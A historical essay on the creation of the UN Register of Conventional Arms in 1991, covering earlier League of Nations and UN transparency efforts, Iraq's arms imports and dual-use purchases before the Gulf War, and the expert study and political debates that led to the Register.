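# The Founding of the UN Register of Conventional Arms after the 1991 Gulf War

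## What is the UN arms register, and what had been tried before it?

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a yearly record of the major weapons that governments report exporting and importing. Conventional arms, such as tanks, fighter aircraft and warships, are weapons that are not nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every member state has one vote, created the Register on 9 December 1991 by 150 votes to none, nine months after a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in the Gulf War. The Register began operating on 1 January 1992.

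An annex to UN General Assembly resolution 46/36 L, *Transparency in Armaments* (1991), sets out the register's rules. By 30 April each year, every member state should send the UN Secretary-General a report, known as a return, on the previous calendar year. The return lists the number of weapons in seven categories that entered or left the state's territory, the other state involved in each transfer, and the country of origin if it differs from the exporter. A tank counts whether the recipient bought it with cash or on credit, bartered for it or received it as a gift. Governments need not report prices. A government with no transfers in the seven categories can submit a nil return. The first returns, for 1992, were due on 30 April 1993.

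In the wording of 1991, slightly simplified, the categories are:

- battle tanks: armoured fighting vehicles of at least 16.5 tonnes with a direct-fire main gun of 75 millimetres or more;
- armoured combat vehicles: armoured vehicles that carry a squad of at least four infantry, or that mount a weapon of 20 millimetres or more or an anti-tank missile launcher;
- large-calibre artillery: guns, howitzers, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 millimetres and above;
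- combat aircraft: aeroplanes armed and equipped to attack targets with missiles, rockets, bombs or guns;
- attack helicopters: helicopters with guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them;
- warships: armed or militarily equipped ships and submarines of 850 tonnes and above;
- missiles and missile systems: guided rockets, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres, and the equipment that launches them.

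Laurance, Wezeman and Wulf (1993) note in *Arms Watch*, a study of the Register's first year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the first five entries closely follow those of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. That treaty capped the forces of the two Cold War alliances. Everything on the Register's list is large and fairly easy to count. The list excludes rifles, ammunition, spare parts and upgrade kits, although an upgrade kit can make an army a good deal stronger.

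### Flows, stocks and the force of a resolution

Imports and exports are flows: they measure what moves in the course of a year. The weapons that a country's forces possess on a given day, its holdings, are a stock. Simple bookkeeping connects the two:

holdings at the end of the year = holdings at the start + imports + national production − exports − losses and scrapping.

A hypothetical country that starts the year with 500 tanks, imports 100, builds 200 and scraps 50 ends the year with 750, but its return to the Register shows only the 100 imports. If it had built all 300 new tanks itself, it could have filed a nil return and still ended the year with 750. An outsider can roughly estimate a country's arsenal by adding up its imports over many years, but only if the country makes few weapons of its own and the outsider knows how many it started with.

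In 1991 the Assembly requested figures on arms transfers and only invited governments to supply whatever background information was available on their holdings and national production. Yet the danger it named in the resolution, an "excessive and destabilizing accumulation of arms", concerns the weapons that states hold.

The word "requested" is also important because resolution 46/36 L is not a treaty. A treaty binds the states that join it, usually by signing and then ratifying it (formally accepting its obligations), and a state that breaks it breaks international law. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly's resolutions on matters of this sort are recommendations to member states, but the Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff. The Secretary-General therefore had to open the Register, but governments did not have to report to it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes in its short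 guide to the Register that it neither restricts transfers nor provides for verification. Because the resolution needed no ratifications, the Register could come into being quickly, 23 days after the vote.

Diplomats call an arrangement like this a transparency measure. A group of government experts gave the term a fairly exact meaning in the United Nations' *Study on ways and means of promoting transparency in international transfers* (1991), which the Assembly had when it created the Register. The experts used "openness" for a government's general policy of making military information public, and "transparency" for the systematic supply of particular information under an international arrangement. They held that transparency works only while the participants think it serves their security. They also reviewed earlier attempts to restrain or publicise the arms trade, and found a long run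 of failures.

### The League of Nations

The oldest international measure on their list, apart from the law of neutrality, is the Brussels Act of 1890. As part of the campaign against the slave trade, governments agreed to ban, rather than record, shipments of all arms except flintlock guns and gunpowder into a belt of Africa running from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south.

The idea of publishing information about the arms trade came after the First World War, when many people believed that regulating the trade would help to keep the peace. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, gave the League general supervision of the arms trade with countries where the common interest required control. The St Germain Convention of 1919 was the first attempt to turn that provision into duties. It set different rules for the items on a long list of armaments and provided for a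 central office at the League that would receive and publish a copy of every export licence.

Twenty-three states signed the convention, but the arms-producing countries had decided to ratify together or not at all, presumably because none of them wanted to disclose its arms orders while a competitor kept its own secret. The United States stayed out of the League and did not ratify. According to the United Nations experts, this was enough to keep the convention from entering into force.

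The League then tried to publish what it could without a treaty. A commission it had set up in 1920 to rewrite the convention proposed a yearbook in 1923. From 1924 to 1938 the League published fifteen volumes of an *Armament Yearbook*, which summarised the peacetime strength and equipment of the world's armed forces and mostly recorded stocks. A separate yearbook, published from 1925 to 1938, covered the international trade in arms, using each country's official figures. Its coverage grew from 23 countries in the first volume to 60 in the last, which also included 64 colonies, protectorates and mandated territories. Laurance and colleagues regard this series as the Register's forerunner, since nobody collected official figures on arms transfers worldwide again until the Register's returns for 1992.

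The League's statistical yearbook appeared for more than a decade and its coverage grew, so it is a little unfair to call it a failure. It stopped as the Second World War approached. Its main weakness was its data. The League's staff used ordinary foreign trade statistics, which recorded the value of goods, and each country classified and valued arms in its own way. Only some governments disclosed where shipments came from or went to. Worst of all, the statistics almost entirely left out heavy artillery, tanks, warships and military aircraft. These correspond to four of the seven categories on the 1991 list, and two of the other three, attack helicopters and guided missiles, were not yet in service anywhere. A reader in 1938 could therefore learn roughly what a country had spent on imported arms, but almost nothing about whether it could invade a neighbour.

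In May 1925 the League held a conference in Geneva on a new draft convention that would fill part of that gap. The draft was mainly intended to stop illicit dealing, not to shrink the legitimate trade. It sorted arms into five classes. Weapons made only for war would need licences from both the exporting and importing governments, while arms that also had civilian uses would need only an export licence. States would publish details of the warships they transferred or built for others, including the guns on board, and the number and destination of the aircraft and aircraft engines they exported. Gunpowder, explosives and other arms would move freely, except into "special zones" in Africa and the Middle East.

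Here the delegates faced the objection, repeated at almost every later attempt, that publicizing arms transfers but not production would expose countries that bought their weapons and not those that made them. According to the United Nations experts, the conference ended without agreement and the rules never gained legal force.

A special committee studied arms production and in 1929 produced a draft that covered both production and trade. The World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, took up the draft. In April 1935 one of the conference's committees reported its unanimous view that effective regulation of both was essential, but it could not agree on how much governments should publish or who should check it. By then governments were rearming, and the matter lapsed.

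### Drafts at the United Nations, 1965 to 1978

For twenty years after the Second World War there was much less interest in the subject. The United Nations experts give several reasons. Governments now largely controlled the arms trade, whereas much of the worry between the wars had been about private dealers. The great powers supplied weapons as part of their alliances and did not want to publicise the details. Dozens of newly independent states were building armed forces from nothing and wanted to buy weapons. In the one notable effort of the 1950s, Britain, France and the United States promised in 1950 to send Israel and the Arab states only the arms they needed for internal security, self-defence and the defence of the region. The promise lapsed with the Suez war of 1956.

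Malta reopened the question of publicity in 1965 with a draft resolution in the First Committee, the General Assembly committee that debates disarmament and sends its drafts to the full Assembly. Under the draft, the Assembly would have invited the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to consider arms transfers and propose "a system of publicity through the United Nations". The First Committee rejected the draft by 19 votes to 18, with 39 abstentions. The number of abstentions looks more like a sign of unease than of firm opposition.

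Denmark, with Iceland, Malta and Norway as co-sponsors, made a more modest proposal in 1968. The Secretary-General would only have had to ask member states what they thought of a United Nations register of arms transfers, of collecting and publishing figures, and of practical steps towards both. This draft did not win enough agreement either. A year or so later, the governments of the Western European Union, a defence organisation, gave their parliamentary assembly a reply that helps to explain the reluctance. The assembly wanted member states to control the trade strictly and stop exports likely to increase the risk of war. The governments answered that an effective agreement would need the support of all the major suppliers, and that much would also depend on the attitude of the buyers. Each government could thus wait for the others, as the producers had done in 1919.

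The 1976 attempt asked for even less, only a factual study of international conventional arms transfers and the views of governments on the subject. It is much better documented than the others. Thirteen countries, including Japan, Singapore, Colombia, Ghana and the Netherlands, proposed the draft in the First Committee, and five more joined them later. Most of the sponsors were small or developing states, but their proposal still raised suspicions that the study would be used to restrict arms sales to poor countries.

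On 1 December, Singapore's delegate, Tan, spent much of his speech answering objections to the draft, according to the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 47th Meeting* (1976). He told the committee that the draft favoured no bloc and was not a first step towards selective control of purchases by developing countries, which held the majority in the Assembly and could steer whatever came of the study. As an opening move, he said, the proposal "could not be more innocuous". Tan also addressed the other standard objection, that nuclear disarmament had to come first. He accepted that priority, but argued that developing countries were actually fighting with conventional weapons. He also pointed out that, by his figures, the firebombing of Tokyo on a single night in March 1945 had killed 79,000 people, compared with 70,000 at Hiroshima.

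Pakistan complained that the draft focused on countries that buy weapons and ignored those that make them, and it proposed amendments to include production. The next morning Japan's delegate, Ogiso, announced a compromise. The sponsors would acknowledge that states need arms for their security, describe the study as "an initial step", and add the word "production" to the title of the following year's agenda item. The United Nations experts later wrote that the sponsors had widened the draft to cover production, but the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the 49th Meeting* (1976) shows that production was added only to the agenda item. The study itself would still have dealt only with transfers. Pakistan said that the compromise did not fully meet its point but withdrew its amendments.

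At that moment India's delegate, Mishra, moved to adjourn the debate, backed by Algeria, Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Yugoslavia. The Assembly's rules allow two speakers on each side of such a motion, followed immediately by a vote. Brazil spoke in favor without giving reasons. Congo also spoke in favor, objecting that the text ignored African concerns about liberation movements, some of which were then at war with colonial or white-minority governments and depended on weapons from abroad. Singapore and Liberia spoke against. The committee adopted the motion by 51 votes to 32, with 33 abstentions, so it never voted on the study.

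The split in the vote had little to do with which countries sold arms and which bought them. The Soviet Union and its allies voted to adjourn, as did India, Brazil and most of the Arab states, including Iraq and Kuwait. The United States and Britain voted to continue, together with Israel, Japan and a mixed group of smaller countries. France and West Germany, both considerable arms exporters, abstained, as did Pakistan. Cameroon and Iceland had both co-sponsored the draft, according to the committee's report, the UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1976), but Cameroon voted to adjourn and Iceland abstained.

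With the Assembly stuck, the two largest suppliers, the United States and the Soviet Union, held four rounds of their own talks on limiting arms transfers in 1977 and 1978. Laurance and colleagues put the two countries' combined share of the arms trade at 80 to 90 per cent by value during the Cold War, so a deal between them would have covered most of it. But limiting transfers is much harder than reporting them, and the talks broke off over a number of differences. Laurance and colleagues say one of these was which items to control.

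A register would have faced the same difficulty. The United Nations experts found no universally accepted definition of an arms transfer, and decided against writing one that would cover every case. It is unclear, for example, whether exports of unarmed helicopters or spare parts should count. Classifying goods by buyer does not settle the question, since armies also buy fuel and medical supplies. A short list of large, recognisable weapons, like the one the Assembly adopted in 1991, avoids most of these problems by leaving out the ambiguous items, though unarmed helicopters can still cause disputes.

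### From a special session to resolution 43/75 I

In 1978 the Assembly held its first special session on disarmament, where many states raised the arms trade. Their suggestions included a UN study and the registration of transfers, but neither appeared in the session's Final Document. The document instead called for negotiations to limit transfers and for consultations among the main suppliers and recipients, with due regard for every state's need to protect itself.

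Private researchers had by then taken over recording the arms trade. SIPRI published a register of it in its first yearbook, for 1968/69, and maintained it from then on, using newspapers, trade journals and other public sources. Unlike the League's tables, its entries named the weapon and the number delivered, but no government vouched for them.

Proposals for an official version kept coming from bodies outside the foreign ministries, none of which could oblige governments to provide data. The International Peace Research Association, a scholarly body, told the special session that the UN should publish a global register every year. In 1980 the Independent Commission on International Development Issues urged governments to agree to disclose their exports of arms and arms factories. In March 1989 the European Parliament asked for a yearly report on the arms exports of the European Community's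 members. That September the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called for an open register of arms production and trade. Every UN member could join, and SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London would help to organise it.

The General Assembly had already adopted a resolution on arms transfers by the time of the two European appeals. On 7 November 1988, Colombia and Italy each introduced a draft on the subject in the First Committee. Colombia had been one of the original sponsors of the 1976 draft, and Italy had abstained on the motion that blocked it. They merged their texts, and Colombia presented the merged draft on 18 November. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 43/75 I on 7 December.

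In the resolution, the Assembly declared that arms transfers deserved serious consideration because of their effects in regions of tension, the harm they could do to economic and social development, and the growth of illicit and covert trafficking. It asked member states to consider tightening their national controls, buying no more arms than their legitimate security required, and being more open about transfers worldwide. The resolution did not call for a register, but it did ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and then, with the help of government experts, study ways to promote transparency in arms transfers "on a universal and non-discriminatory basis".

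The 1988 proposal was close in substance to the one the First Committee had refused to vote on in 1976. Its wording probably helped, since "universal and non-discriminatory" addressed the suspicion that Tan had failed to dispel in 1976. The text covered national controls on production as well as transport, and illicit trafficking was a concern that buyers and sellers could share. Relations between Washington and Moscow had also improved greatly by the end of 1988, so Cold War disputes no longer stood in the way of such a proposal. It is hard to tell from the documents how much each of these factors mattered.

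The Assembly wanted the study for its autumn 1991 session. The experts first met in January 1990, a little over six months before Iraq invaded Kuwait.

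## How did Iraq arm itself before 1990, and what did outsiders know?

By January 1990 Iraq had been buying arms on a huge scale for almost ten years. Its president, Saddam Hussein, had invaded Iran in September 1980 and become stuck in a war that lasted until August 1988. Iraq's military spending rose from 6.9 per cent of national output in 1979 to 29.1 per cent in 1984, while Britain was spending about 5 per cent, according to *Arming Saddam* (1991), a briefing by the British pressure group Campaign Against Arms Trade, based partly on SIPRI's figures. Iraq came out of the war with a large, experienced army and heavy debts. On 2 August 1990 it invaded Kuwait.

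Iraq's army imported most of its equipment as finished weapons. Iraq also made some weapons, altered others, and bought foreign machinery and electronics that could be used in either a civilian factory or a weapons plant. By 1990 anyone with access to a good library could find out roughly how many tanks and aircraft Iraq had imported. The trade in machinery was mostly hidden from the public, though not from the governments that licensed it.

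### Finished weapons

SIPRI's database of arms transfers is the fullest record of Iraq's arms imports. SIPRI assigns each type of weapon a standard value, so the figures below measure the volume of equipment Iraq received rather than the price it paid. They are in millions of US dollars at 1990 values.

| Year | Soviet Union and Warsaw Pact allies | France | China | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
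| 1980 | 1,665 | 241 | 0 | 126 | 2,032 |
| 1981 | 1,780 | 731 | 0 | 228 | 2,739 |
| 1982 | 2,023 | 673 | 217 | 298 | 3,211 |
| 1983 | 1,898 | 779 | 745 | 852 | 4,274 |
| 1984 | 2,857 | 883 | 1,065 | 122 | 4,927 |
| 1985 | 2,601 | 700 | 1,036 | 157 | 4,494 |
| 1986 | 2,663 | 251 | 918 | 165 | 3,997 |
| 1987 | 2,719 | 214 | 887 | 301 | 4,121 |
| 1988 | 1,202 | 355 | 301 | 439 | 2,297 |
| 1989 | 1,319 | 113 | 23 | 114 | 1,569 |
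| 1990 | 537 | 281 | 0 | 33 | 851 |
| Total | 21,264 | 5,221 | 5,192 | 2,835 | 34,512 |

The Soviet Union and its allies supplied 62 per cent of the total, and France and China about 15 per cent each. The United States supplied less than 1 per cent, all of it helicopters. Deliveries peaked in 1984 and fell steeply after 1987. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, it was importing less than in any year of its war with Iran.

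The database lists about 4,300 battle tanks delivered to Iraq between 1980 and 1990, 2,500 of them Chinese, and about 600 combat aircraft, more than half of them Soviet. It also lists some 3,500 guns, heavy mortars and rocket launchers, and 840 Scuds, Soviet ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 kilometres.

Estimates from The Economist, reproduced in Ahewar's *Sources of Iraqi Weaponry between 1973-2002*, put Iraq's tank force at 2,700 in 1980 and Iran's at 1,740. With 4,300 imported tanks and no losses, Iraq would have had 7,000 in 1990. Widely quoted estimates for that year range from about 4,500 to 5,500, and losses in the war presumably explain most of the gap. Adding imports to the 1980 total would therefore have overstated the tank force by between a quarter and a half. The 1990 estimates also give Iraq roughly 3,000 artillery pieces and 500 to 700 combat aircraft.

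Dollar estimates vary even more, partly because they cover different things. *Trends in Conventional Arms Transfers to the Third World by Major Supplier* (Grimmett 1990), a public report for the US Congress, put deliveries to Iraq from 1982 to 1989 at $45.7 billion. SIPRI's total for those years is $28.9 billion. Grimmett's figure includes spare parts, construction, services and training at estimated selling prices, whereas SIPRI counts only major weapons. For 1981 to 1985, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated about $24 billion, according to the Library of Congress, and SIPRI's total is $19.6 billion. The Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a total of $75 billion for 1971 to 1988, which made Iraq the world's largest arms importer over that period.

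SIPRI and Grimmett give similar figures for the Soviet bloc's share. The Soviet Union and other Communist suppliers apart from China account for 62 per cent of the deliveries Grimmett counts for 1982 to 1989, and the Soviet bloc accounts for 60 per cent of SIPRI's. But China's share is 9 per cent in Grimmett's figures and 18 per cent in SIPRI's, probably because China sold cheaply, which lowers its share of the money but not of the equipment.

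The French share is less certain. SIPRI's 1989 yearbook credited France with 28 per cent of the major weapons that Iraq received during the war with Iran, but its current database gives about 15 per cent. SIPRI revises its values every year as new data come in, so today's table does not quite match what readers could have seen in 1990. American estimates also changed. The Congressional Research Service report for 1981 to 1988 put the non-Communist European share of all arms deals with Iran and Iraq at 23 per cent, and Grimmett's edition a year later, which covered 1982 to 1989, put it at 15 per cent.

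### Why so many countries sold, and how Iraq paid

By 1987, 30 countries had supplied Iraq with arms, and 26 of them had also supplied Iran, according to a SIPRI count cited by Campaign Against Arms Trade. In some cases the government concerned did not know of the deal or did not support it.

The Soviet Union had been Iraq's main supplier since the early 1970s. According to Grimmett, it exported weapons partly to earn hard currency. It also had little wish to see revolutionary Iran win while its own army was fighting Islamist rebels in neighbouring Afghanistan. Even so, it stopped deliveries in November 1980, soon after Iraq attacked Iran, and resumed them only after Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in mid-1981. The embargo hardly shows in the yearly figures because Poland, Czechoslovakia and other Soviet allies kept delivering weapons.

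Although the embargo was brief, it pushed Iraq to find other suppliers and build its own arms industry. Iraq had already begun to diversify its suppliers. The Library of Congress puts the Soviet share of Iraq's military equipment at 95 per cent in 1972 and 63 per cent in 1979, although SIPRI's figures show the Soviet bloc's share above 90 per cent in 1979.

France's motives were mainly economic. It had bought about a quarter of its oil from Iraq in the 1970s, and sales of Mirage fighters and Exocet anti-ship missiles helped to balance the trade. Grimmett observes that the big Western European exporters generally did not tie arms sales to foreign policy, which made them useful to buyers the United States had turned down. China could supply basic weapons and ammunition cheaply and in large quantities, and it sold to both Iran and Iraq. From 1982 to 1989 the two countries together accounted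 for 55 per cent of China's arms deals with the Third World.

Smaller exporters among the industrialising countries of South America and Asia also used the Iran-Iraq War to raise their arms exports and win other kinds of contracts, according to *Arms Merchants in the Gulf War* (1984), an article from MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. *Profiteering on the Iran-Iraq war*, written in the war's seventh year, adds that demand elsewhere was low at the time. The war therefore kept new suppliers in business and revived the private arms market, both legal and illegal.

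Iraq began the war rich in oil money, but by 1983 its oil income was falling while the cost of the war rose. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which feared Iran's revolution, gave or lent it tens of billions of dollars. Arms suppliers also sold to it on credit, and some were never fully repaid. By August 1990 Iraq owed French arms companies £2.16 billion, and the French government was due to sign a credit agreement covering the debt on the day of the invasion. Iraq still owed Russia more than $5 billion for Soviet weapons in 2003, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2003), though this military news site gives no source for the figure.

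Britain's role was smaller and more awkward. From December 1984 its guidelines barred the sale of "lethal" equipment to Iran or Iraq, and new orders that would significantly help either to prolong the war. Lethal equipment was hard to distinguish from non-lethal. Colin Chandler, the head of the government's arms export office, said in 1986 that "there is no such thing as a 'non-lethal' weapon". Britain sold Iraq military Land Rovers and radar.

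It also guaranteed bank loans to Iraq of £250 million in 1983, £340 million for 1989 and £250 million for 1990, when Iraq was already almost £80 million behind on its payments. The terms of the 1983 loan barred Iraq from spending the money on equipment for the war, but Campaign Against Arms Trade points out that a loan for civilian projects may have freed other money for the army. When the trade minister Lord Trefgarne defended the credits in the House of Lords in December 1989, he said that only Saudi Arabia had larger oil reserves.

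### Weapons made or altered in Iraq

Iraq's own arms production is the hardest part of the build-up to measure. Haycraft writes in *Bed, Ba’ath, and Beyond, part 2* that the industry grew so fast during the war with Iran that by 1990 Iraq was close to meeting all its own needs. That seems too strong, since Iraq still received more than $1.9 billion worth of foreign arms in 1989, by Grimmett's figures, and its factories depended on imported machines.

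The Scud is the clearest example of Iraqi work on a foreign weapon. An unmodified Scud fired from Iraq could not reach Tehran or Tel Aviv. In Project 1728, Iraqi engineers reworked the missile's casing so it could carry more fuel and fly farther. Iraq fired these longer-range missiles at Tel Aviv in 1991, and one of them killed American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. A record of imports could have included the original Scuds, but not the change that put Tehran and Tel Aviv within range.

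Outsiders also had trouble telling whether Iraq's chemical weapons were produced domestically or supplied from abroad. SIPRI (1984) reported in a May fact sheet that a United Nations team had confirmed one of Iran's allegations of chemical attack, but it was still uncertain whether the chemicals had come from Iraq or from another country.

### Machinery, computers and a missile laboratory

Dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, fast computers and electronic test equipment, have both civilian and military uses. American trade in these goods with Iraq is unusually well documented because the US Commerce Department published a list of the export licences it had granted for Iraq on 11 March 1991. *Licensing Mass Destruction*, a study by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, analyses 771 licences from the list, granted between 1985 and August 1990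 for goods worth more than $1.5 billion. A licence only permits a sale, so the goods that reached Iraq may have been worth much less.

Some of the goods were meant for Sa'ad 16, Iraq's largest missile research centre. In February 1985 the Iraqi state body that ran it sent a description of the project to Gildemeister Projecta, the German company in charge of buying its equipment. The letter listed 78 laboratories, including four for testing fuel mixtures and other materials, two for control and navigation systems and one for measuring the aerodynamics of models. The Commerce Department reportedly received a copy with the first licence applications that year. In May Gildemeister applied to export a $60,000 computer to the Iraqi body, and the department approved the sale six weeks later.

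In November 1986 the Defense Department warned the Commerce Department in writing that intelligence linked Sa'ad 16 to missile development. Two months later Commerce approved $850,000 worth of measuring, calibrating and testing equipment for a "Research and Development Center", which an earlier Iraqi letter had identified as another name for Sa'ad 16. In February 1987 Commerce approved $290,000 worth of precision electronic and photographic equipment for the body that ran the site. Of the eight computer sales to that body, Commerce approved seven after the Defense Department's warning.

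Early in 1989 the CIA called a special meeting on Iraq for the agencies that dealt with exports. The Commerce Department declined to attend, saying that its "judgment might be contaminated". The site was no longer a secret by then, since the German magazine Stern had published a list of its laboratories in January. That June, Commerce approved a small sale of communications and tracking equipment to the site.

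In another case, early in 1988, the department licensed $1.4 million worth of machine tools and lasers for an Iraqi enterprise that bought equipment for the Scud project. The buyer hardly concealed its purpose, since the stated use was general military repair, including "rocketcases". Neither application went to the State Department or the Defense Department.

Part of the explanation is that American export controls were designed to keep goods out of the Soviet bloc. When the Pentagon reviewed an application, it was usually to judge whether the goods might end up there. The committee that reviewed nuclear-related exports saw only 24 of the 771 cases.

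The Wisconsin Project wanted Congress to take dual-use licensing away from the Commerce Department, so it had reason to present the record in the worst light. In its study, the group inferred only that American machine tools may have helped build the missile that hit Dhahran. The record of approvals is much more reliable because it comes from the department's own list.

A book review in Middle East Quarterly argues that German companies did far more than American or any other firms to support Iraq's chemical, nuclear and other unconventional weapons programmes. In Britain the scandal centred on Matrix Churchill, a Coventry machine-tool maker that had come under Iraqi ownership. The government prosecuted three of its executives for breaking export rules, but the trial collapsed in November 1992 after evidence emerged that officials had known of the machines' military uses. An inquiry under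 the judge Sir Richard Scott published five volumes on British exports to Iraq in February 1996, when the Register was in its fifth year.

### What was public in August 1990

Iraq's main arms suppliers were never much of a secret. In March 1984 *The Iraq–Iran War and the Arms Trade* (Brzoska 1984), a SIPRI fact sheet that anyone could quote freely, set out who was arming the two sides. That July MERIP printed tables of suppliers based on SIPRI's data. It reported that the Soviet Union had resumed its role as Iraq's major supplier, and described France's part and the arrival of new sellers.

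A secret CIA assessment from May 1984, which the agency released in 2021 with redactions, gives much the same account. Moscow was again the main supplier, Eastern Europe had filled the gap early in the war, China's arms complemented Soviet equipment, and France led the Western European suppliers. Brazil, Egypt and South Korea were "cashing in". The CIA probably had better information on individual deals, but a newspaper reader with access to SIPRI's work could have known almost as much about the broad pattern.

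Several other sources were public. The International Institute for Strategic Studies published yearly estimates of each country's forces, which came closest to a public record of holdings. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Congressional Research Service published dollar figures. Grimmett's report, dated 19 June 1990, ranked Iraq just behind Saudi Arabia as the Third World's largest arms recipient since 1982. But it showed that the value of deliveries to Iraq fell by 35 per cent between the first and second halves of that period, and nothing in its account of the Iraqi market suggests alarm. Laurance and colleagues judge that only SIPRI's series was both up to date and detailed enough to assess the military effects of the arms trade.

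Governments were more willing to publicise their rivals' exports than their own. In 1987 the US Defense Department described Moscow's extensive military assistance to Iraq. The British government did not publish its export licences and called details of particular deals commercially confidential. In October 1990, more than two months after the invasion of Kuwait, it was still refusing to tell Parliament the annual value of its arms sales to Iraq, though it had released similar figures for Malaysia.

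This secrecy allowed some wild estimates. Campaign Against Arms Trade estimated from press reports and a manufacturer's catalogue that Iraq had deployed 2,500 British Cymbeline radars, used to locate enemy artillery, in Kuwait and southern Iraq, but SIPRI's database lists ten.

The public knew least about dual-use goods. Stern and other German publications had written about Sa'ad 16 in 1989, but American law normally required the government to keep licence applications secret, as the Wisconsin Project noted. Even officials did not always know what was leaving the country. In 1989 the Commerce Department told a New Jersey company that it needed no licence to sell Iraq a sophisticated furnace, although the company worried that it could help Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. The Pentagon learned of the sale and intervened, and the White House blocked it in June 1990, a few weeks before the invasion.

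Much of the rest came out after the war. Investigative reporters compiled lists of firms and the goods they had sold to Iraq. The Commerce Department published its own list in March 1991. Its internal records noted that the buyer of some radar test equipment was "involved in military matters", but officials deleted the remark before publication. In April the US Treasury identified Iraqi Airways, which had obtained American navigation equipment, as a front for Iraq's arms buyers.

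The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its long-range missiles and open them to inspection. The biggest discovery came that summer, when UN and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly with electromagnetic equipment that foreign intelligence services had largely missed. The agency had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years without detecting the programme, a failure that later led to stricter inspections worldwide.

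## How did calls to control the arms trade become a plan to report it?

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops entered Kuwait, the Security Council imposed an embargo on nearly all trade with Iraq, including arms. Arms sales to other countries continued. That same month, President George H. W. Bush used a national security waiver to send Saudi Arabia 12 more F-15 fighters, which removed a limit Congress had set on Saudi purchases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Hope for Arms Trade Restraint* (1992), a report and open letter urging Bush's successor to rein in arms exports.

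Early in 1991 politicians began to demand limits on sales to other countries too. Yet by September the proposal with the widest support was a UN register, which would record sales but not limit them. Part of the reason was that a group of experts was already studying how to publicise the arms trade when the war began, and nobody had a comparable plan for restricting it.

### The experts' study

The government experts whom the Secretary-General had appointed under resolution 43/75 I finished their second session in New York on 27 July 1990, six days before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Their chairman, the Italian ambassador Eugenio Plaja, wrote in a paper for a UN symposium in Florence that year that a general register "might prove somewhat difficult to establish in the first instance" (quoted by Laurance and colleagues). He thought it better not to neglect smaller steps, such as model reporting methods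 that two countries or a region could adopt. Yasushi Akashi, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, was more pessimistic and concluded that registering conventional arms was a non-starter at the United Nations.

The third session opened on 21 January 1991, four days after coalition aircraft began bombing Iraq, and closed on 1 February while the air war continued. The group's East German member had left on 3 October 1990, when East Germany ceased to exist. Plaja had chaired only the first two sessions, and he died before the experts finished their work. His successor, Ian McDonald, worked on arms exports as head of the Defence Export Services Secretariat at Britain's Ministry of Defence. He led the group through the sessions that produced the register proposal.

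After a fourth session, the experts unanimously approved their report on 5 July 1991. By then, the group had members from eighteen countries. Several had armed Iraq, including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and Egypt, and several bought most of their weapons abroad, including Peru, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. France and China, Iraq's two largest suppliers outside the Soviet bloc, had no expert in the group.

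The United Nations experts recommended "a universal and non-discriminatory arms transfer register" with five features:

- governments could put it into operation promptly;
- all states would take part, buyers as well as sellers;
- every state could supply its figures in a standard form, so that readers could compare them;
- the information would be good enough to build confidence, encourage restraint and reveal trends in the arms trade in time;
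- the register could later grow to cover more, if required.

A register has to be simple to start promptly, but a simple one may not contain enough information to reveal a dangerous trend. The experts therefore proposed starting small and leaving room for expansion. They admitted that some people would find reports on transfers insufficient, and suggested that governments could gradually add information on their holdings, procurement and military doctrines. They left the UN to decide which weapons to include and what reporting procedure to use.

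The experts had a working model in the standardised figures on military spending that about 40 governments were already sending the UN. They thought arms transfers might be technically easier to report, if governments could agree on a workable definition and kept to basic facts.

It is unclear how far the war changed the experts' minds. They wrote that events in the Persian Gulf had shown the effects of arms build-ups dramatically, and they wanted the UN to set up its system "without delay". But their chapter on possible measures lists a register as one of several options, alongside talks between pairs of states and the publication of national laws. The urgent language is in the introduction and the conclusions. This may be because the experts did their analysis before the war and made their recommendations afterwards, but the report does not show when they drafted each part.

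The war may have changed the experts' views, but it did not change their instructions. The Assembly had asked them in 1988 for ways to promote transparency, and they considered designing limits on transfers to be beyond the scope of their study. Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, who had called for restraint in arms transfers for years, wrote in his foreword that he attached "the greatest importance" to the register. The UN issued the report on 9 September 1991, in time for the autumn session.

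### What governments proposed, February to July 1991

The early demands for control came mostly from Washington. On 6 February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker told a House committee that the time had come to "reduce the arms flow into an area that is already very over-militarized". A month later Bush told Congress that it would be tragic if Middle Eastern countries now began a new arms race. Between the two speeches, on the day the war ended, the administration announced it was selling Egypt 46 F-16 fighters, with bombs and missiles, for $1.6 billion.

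Some members of Congress wanted to go much further. Romano Mazzoli called for a ban on all arms sales. Five senior members of the House proposed that the United States pause arms sales to the Middle East while Bush negotiated rules with the other big exporters. One of them, the majority leader Richard Gephardt, suggested that the United States could then sponsor a Security Council resolution suspending all military supplies to the region.

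The arms industry and the administration replied that other countries would take the business. Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew told Congress in July that a unilateral moratorium was "a non-starter", the term Akashi had used for a register. Congress weakened the bill at each stage, and the version it passed in October only told the administration to keep talking to the other exporters.

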